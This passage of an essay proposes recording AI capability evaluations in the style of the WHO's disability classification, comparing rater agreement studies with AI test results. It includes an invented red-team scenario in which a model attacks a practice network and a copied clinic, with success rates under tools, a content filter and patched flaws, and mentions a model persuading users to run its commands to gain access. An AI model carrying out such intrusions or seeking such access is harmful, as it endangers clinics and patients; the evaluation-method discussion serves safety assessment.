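| Chatbot | Has the full written scenario | 94.9% | 5.1% | 1 |
| Chatbot | Learns the symptoms from a participant | About 69% | About 31% | 2 |
| *Change of subject* | | | | |
| Participant | Has a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Over 65.5% | 3 |
| Participant | Has only their usual sources | Under about 48% | Over about 52% | 3 |

The last row comes from the trial's odds ratio. A success rate of 34.5 percent means odds of 0.345/0.655, or 0.527. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, which gives 0.927, or a success rate of 48 percent.

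Separating the subjects helps, because each half of the table now supports a fair comparison. But the digits don't show the trial's most important finding for the public, that people named conditions better without the chatbots, because both groups of participants get a 3.

The record also has no place for a likely reason for the result, which is that patients differ in what they know about medicine and how they describe their symptoms. In the ICF these are personal factors, which have no codes. A record of a trial with novices would have the same gap, since it could describe the laboratory in detail but not the novices' training.

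### An invented cyberattack record

The following example is invented. A developer tests a new model by having it try to break into a small practice network, 20 times in each setup. The developer then builds a copy of a clinic's network, with the known software flaws repaired and staff watching for alarms. The model has the same tools in this test, but runs through the developer's product, which has a content filter.

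| Entry | Result | Shortfall | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component skill: finding the flaw in a program it is shown | 90% of programs | 10% | 1 |
| Task without tools: breaking into the practice network | 0 of 20 runs | 100% | 4 |
| Task with the standard harness | 14 of 20 runs | 30% | 2 |
| Task in the described setting: the copy of the clinic | 1 of 20 runs | 95% | 3 |

In the ICF's order, the entry for the task is "breaking into a small network .342". The component skill has its own line because the WHO forbids coders from inferring one layer from another. A model that is good at finding flaws may still fail to use them to break in, as this model does without tools.

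To record barriers and facilitators, the developer changes one feature of the copied clinic at a time. With the filter off, the model succeeds in 4 of 20 runs. With the filter off and the known flaws left open, it succeeds in 13. The WHO leaves the severity of a barrier to the coder's judgment, but an evaluator could read the change in percentage points on the same bands:

- The tools raise success from 0 to 70 percent on the practice network, so they are a substantial facilitator (+3).
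- The filter lowers success from 20 to 5 percent in the clinic, so it is a mild barrier (.1).
- The repairs lower success from 65 to 20 percent in the clinic, so they are a moderate barrier (.2).

Both barriers protect the clinic and its patients, and the record should include this. The sizes of the barriers also depend on the order of the tests. The developer tested the filter only with the repairs in place, so nobody knows how well it protects a clinic that has not installed them.

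The part of the record about people stays empty until somebody is harmed. Suppose a criminal later uses the model to shut down a real clinic. The entries for the warehouse worker who loses her physiotherapy would again be e580.3 for the closed clinic and d850.4 for her job. Another patient with the same injury, who finds a place at a neighboring clinic within a week and keeps working, might have the entries e580.1 and d850.0. Because the attack was the same for both patients, an investigator who saw the difference would look at whether nearby clinics had places available.

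### What the record adds to "threshold reached"

Suppose the developer promised in advance to treat the model as dangerous if it broke into the practice network in at least half of its runs. It succeeded in 70 percent, so the verdict is "threshold reached".

The record and the verdict lead to the same decision about publishing the weights, which is to keep them private. Published copies would not include the filter, and without it the model succeeded in 65 percent of runs against a clinic with open flaws.

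The record could change a decision to sell access through the filtered product. A developer with only the verdict would add safeguards, most obviously a stronger filter. But the repairs lowered success by 45 points, while the filter lowered it by 15, which suggests that repairs matter more. The developer might give software suppliers early access to the model and delay the release until clinics had time to install the repairs. It should also run the missing test, with the filter on and the flaws unrepaired, because many clinics will be in that position. A clinic's security staff could use the record to decide what to do first, whereas they would learn from the verdict only that a dangerous model exists.

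The model failed every time without tools, so it was rated 4. That rating is reassuring about selling the model without tools only if the developer can prevent customers from connecting it to their own.

The verdict is quick, though, and lets outsiders check whether the developer kept its promise. With a long record, a developer under commercial pressure could quote the 5 percent and leave out the 65. If the developer decides in advance which line of the record triggers which action, it can avoid this and have both a verdict and the evidence behind it.

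More digits do not make the evidence more precise. With 14 successes in 20 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 46 to 88 percent. The shortfall could be from 12 to 54 percent, so the correct digit could be 1, 2 or 3. Counts such as "14 of 20" are as short as a code and let the reader see this uncertainty.

### Do two raters write the same digit?

People have used the ICF for 25 years, so there is evidence about how well its own records work. One test is whether two professionals who assess the same person choose the same digit. Researchers usually report this as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

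κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Exploring clinician-reported assessments of capacity and performance qualifiers in the ICF* (Kaarsbo, Phillip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Grill and colleagues in which observers rated how well 25 hospital patients could lift and carry objects. The observers chose the same digit 52 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 25 percent agreement: (0.52 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.36. The observers agreed best on 0, 1 and 4 and had trouble telling 2 from 3, the same two digits the WHO confused in its example of the man with the cane.

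*Health measurement using the ICF* (Okochi, Utsunomiya and Takahashi, 2005), a much larger study, covered more of the classification. Pairs of care professionals in Japan rated 742 older people within a week of each other. Their agreement was moderate. Weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, averaged 0.46 for body functions and 0.55 for activities and participation. The researchers chose people whose condition was stable, so real changes during the week probably explain little of the disagreement.

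The same raters also used a simple four-part scale with illustrations, and its weighted kappas were between 0.75 and 0.80, so the people were not especially hard to assess. Experience helped with the ICF, where agreement on body functions averaged 0.58 when both raters had at least eight years of experience and 0.41 when both had less. Some categories did not suit these people, and raters could not assess sexual functions in 96 percent of cases or school education in 90 percent.

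AI evaluators have an easier task in one respect, since a program can check whether a model retrieved a secret file, and two people reading the log will agree. They would disagree more about how strong a clinic's defenses were or whether a partial success counts. They might also choose different harnesses. Three teams that tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games got 13.3, 38.3 and 95.35 percent, which would give digits of 3, 3 and 1. (The last shortfall, 4.65 percent, falls between two of the WHO's bands and has to be rounded up.)

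### Has anyone measured capacity as the ICF defines it?

Kaarsbo and colleagues screened more than 5,000 records for studies in which clinicians rated adults' capacity or performance as the WHO defines them, with a clear scoring method. They found five, all about walking or using the arms and hands. Four converted existing test results into ICF digits, and only Grill and colleagues designed an assessment for the purpose. None of the five checked whether the boundaries between the digits matched meaningful differences in patients' lives.

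The five studies also set those boundaries in very different ways. Two scored the distance patients walked as a percentage of the distance a formula predicted, so a patient who walked 60 percent of the predicted distance got a 2. Caporaso and colleagues timed a test of hand skill and set the boundaries from the spread of times among ten healthy young adults, who averaged about 89 seconds. Anyone who took more than 128 seconds got a 4, a "complete" problem, even though they had finished the test.

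In a study of stroke patients by Benito García and colleagues, the raw results for walking short distances improved after treatment, but the improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers converted the results into ICF digits. The same loss of information would hide OpenAI's gain with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the studies didn't state whether they were measuring capacity or performance, or whether patients had aids. So clinicians have rarely used the distinction between capacity and performance, which is what makes the ICF attractive to AI evaluators. The review left out children, patients' own reports and publications in other languages, so it may have missed some uses. But although clinicians have had since 2001 to develop the method, there is no finished version for AI evaluators to borrow.

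### Do activity and participation come apart?

Users of the ICF can divide its shared list between activities and participation in four ways. They can assign each chapter to one or the other, count some chapters as both, treat detailed items as activities and broad ones as participation, or count everything as both. Under the third option, crawling is an activity and moving around is participation. Two hospitals that chose different options could describe the same patient identically and still report different amounts of participation.

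Researchers have tested the distinction between activity and participation with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If the two are different, their questions should form different groups. Jette, Haley and Kooyoomjian, in *Are the ICF Activity and Participation Dimensions Distinct?*, found this pattern in 150 adults aged 60 or over. Their 48 questions formed separate groups for mobility, daily activities and social participation.

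A later study, *Blending activity and participation sub-domains of the ICF* (2007), did not confirm it. The study used 83 questions with 272 patients who had recently received care after a hospital stay. The questions formed five groups, including mobility, daily activity and two kinds of participation, but the study concludes that there was no clear line between activity and participation. The two studies used different questions and patients, so they do not settle whether activity and participation are separate. They suggest that areas of life, such as getting around, are easier to find in the data than the ICF's distinction between the two.

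Even people who agree that participation is separate from activity measure it differently. In a 2018 review, Van de Velde, Coussens and colleagues found 18 questionnaires for measuring participation. Some count how often a person does something, some ask how limited the person feels, and others combine several such measures. *Difficult to measure constructs* recommends replacing the ICF's shared list with one list for activity and another for participation.

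AI evaluators would have the same problem with "issuing a refund" and "handling a company's refunds". They could avoid much of it by naming the setting instead of the level. "Issued the correct refund in a test account" and "handled a week of real requests with two colleagues" are clear without anyone having to decide which is participation.

### Ability, opportunity and will

The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt has a deeper objection to the ICF's terms, capacity and performance. He argues that a person does something only when they have the ability, the opportunity and the will to do it. Capacity covers ability, but performance mixes all three, so a record that a man does not walk to the shops could mean that his leg is weak, the street is blocked or he prefers to stay in. Nordenfelt thinks that what a person actually does is not part of their health, and he proposes replacing the entry for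 performance with one for opportunity. Reinhardt, Cieza and colleagues responded in *Commentary on Nordenfelt's 'On Health, ability and activity'*.

The WHO partly avoids the problem by telling coders to leave out free choices, but they must then find out why the man stays in. Clinicians may also reasonably want to know what he does, because a patient who can walk but never does will lose strength. Nordenfelt's objection is therefore stronger against calling performance part of health than against recording it.

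His three terms fit AI better than the ICF's two. Ability, opportunity and will correspond roughly to what evaluators call capabilities, affordances and propensities, though a propensity need not involve a will. His entry for opportunity would also give the ICF a place to record contextual capabilities, such as an agent's ability to make a fraudulent payment with the access it has today.

The distinction also shows a mistake in the invented record. The developer told the model to attack the copied clinic, so the 3 in the first position shows what the model can do in that setting when someone wants it to, not what it would do in use. A real entry for performance would need evidence from use, such as a search of three months of logs for attacks that nobody requested.

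### Shorter lists and better instructions

Disability researchers have found several remedies for the ICF's problems. One is the "core set", a short list of codes for a particular disease or purpose, which helps clinicians choose among the ICF's 1,424 codes. *Development of a clinical tool for rating the body function categories* reports that a general set has seven codes and a set for rehabilitation has 30. According to *Methodological characteristics of cross-sectional studies validating ICF-CSs*, researchers make a core set by reviewing the literature, surveying experts and interviewing people with the condition, and then agreeing on the first version at an international conference.

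A core set lists what clinicians should assess but not how, and written rating guides help with that. *Supporting the clinical use of the ICF in Japan* reports a weighted kappa over 0.60 with a guide for the 30-category set, and over 0.70 for familiar activities such as walking. Kappa was lower for vaguer categories such as carrying out a daily routine. *The reliability and validity of rehabilitation set of the international classification* reports that two raters in China who used the same set with 121 cancer patients also agreed well. These figures are better than those from Japan in 2005, but the studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gain came from the guides.

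Even with good agreement, the five-step scale would still have a problem. *Reliability, construct validity and measurement potential of the ICF comprehensive core set* tested a core set for osteoarthritis. For five of its 11 activity items, the steps of the scale did not come in the expected order as patients' difficulties increased, so the researchers had to merge some of the steps.

The WHO's own questionnaire, WHODAS 2.0, asks people how much difficulty they had over the past 30 days in six areas: understanding and communicating, getting around, self-care, getting along with others, household and work activities, and taking part in the community. Its total combines 36 answers, which makes it steadier than a single digit. *Factor Structure of an ICF-Based Measure of Activity and Participations for Adults* (Liao, Yen and colleagues, 2022) reports that when people answered twice, the reliability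 coefficient was between 0.69 and 0.89 for single questions and 0.98 for the total. These coefficients measure whether people repeat their own answers, so they aren't comparable with the kappas above, which measure agreement between two raters.

Liao and colleagues studied a version that Taiwan uses to decide who is eligible for disability support. It asks most questions twice, once about life with the person's usual aids and helpers and once about life without them. Paired entries can be collected across a whole country. By the end of 2014, Taiwan had about 7,700 certified testers, who had each trained for around six and a half hours. But the second question is about the person's real surroundings without help, so Taiwan did not have to define a standard environment. Answers to that question can also be guesses, since many people have not recently tried to manage without their aids.

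The Model Disability Survey, which the WHO developed with the World Bank, covers a sample of the whole population and collects data on people's surroundings as well as their functioning. It scores capacity and performance on separate scales from 0 to 100, using methods from the same family as item response theory. A scale with 100 steps avoids giving 13.3 and 38.3 percent the same score of 3.

AI evaluators could copy most of this, and some of it would be easier for them. They can take a model's tools away and run the test again, where Taiwan's testers have to ask people to imagine it. They could agree on a core set for cyberattacks with about eight entries:

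- a component skill
- the task in a standard harness
- the task in the best harness found within a stated budget
- the task in a described setting
- the filter and other safeguards
- the target's defenses
- the skill of the user
- the people affected

The invented record has no entry for the user, an omission that a fixed list can help prevent. Hospitals should have a say in such a list, just as patients do in a core set. Whoever writes the list would also need to watch for a bias toward tools. *Comparing the content of instruments assessing environmental factors using the International Classification* (Alvarelhão, Silva and colleagues, 2012) compared six questionnaires about people's surroundings and found that most concentrated on products and technology, with fewer questions about attitudes or services. An AI evaluator might similarly list every tool but leave out the fact that the night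 shift ignores alarms.

### Who would set the standard environment?

The WHO asks for a standard environment but does not specify one for each activity, so clinicians rely on the makers of particular tests to define it. The six-minute walk test, for example, has a clear standard environment, with a 30-meter corridor, cones, a stopwatch and fixed instructions. But the test is a poor match for the ICF's category of walking long distances, which begins at one kilometer.

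AI evaluation seems likely to develop in the same way. ARC Prize already sets a standard harness for its games, and a group that builds practice networks could do the same for cyberattack tests. Developers know their models best, but they would benefit from a standard that makes a dangerous model look weak. A government body such as the EU's AI Office would have more authority and less to gain from a particular result, but it might take years to agree on a harness that is out of date within months. It would probably work best for independent test makers to write the standards and for regulators to decide which ones to recognize.

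Whoever sets the standard test environment will have to replace it. A clinic floor from 2001 is still a fair place to test walking, but the official ARC-AGI-3 harness of July 2026 kept GPT-5.6 Sol from showing most of what it could do. When test makers introduce a new harness, they could run several older models in both the old and new ones, so that readers can tell whether higher scores come from better models or a better harness. They would also need to keep some tasks secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

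### Would a simpler scheme do?

Evaluators could avoid much of this work by using a scheme that AI researchers have already proposed. Sharkey and colleagues divide what a system can do into absolute, reachable and contextual capabilities. Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluations into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

| Question | ICF-style record | Sharkey and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
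|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model do in a setup that is the same for all models? | Yes | No | Not specified |
| What could it do with access it might obtain? | No | Yes | No |
| Which features of the setting help or hinder it? | Yes, one by one | Partly, as affordances | Not one by one |
| What happens when people use it? | In a separate record | No | Yes |
| What did a particular person lose? | Yes, if related to health | No | Partly |
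| What happens to society? | No | No | Yes |

Sharkey and colleagues' scheme is better than the ICF's for an agent that might seek more access. In the invented case, they would ask whether a model without tools could obtain some, perhaps by persuading a user to run its commands, and the ICF-style record has no line for this. Their scheme also needs only three terms. But it has no standard setup, so it would not help a reader compare two models that different teams tested with different tools.

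The three layers are most useful for planning a program of tests. A developer that had filled in only the first layer would see that it had no evidence about users. The layers are less useful for recording a single result, because "capability" could refer to the model with or without its tools.

An ordinary results table could hold most of what the ICF-style record adds. The table would need a column for the setup and at least two rows for each task, one for the standard setup and one for the setting that matters for the decision. Evaluators could do this without the ICF's letters, digits or 1,424 categories.

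Nobody has tested whether even this much would improve decisions, but the experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give the same results to three groups of people who advise on releases. One group would get a verdict, another a table with setups, and the third a full record in the ICF's form. The researchers could then compare how often each group noticed a missing test, such as a test of the filter with the flaws left open, and how long it took them.
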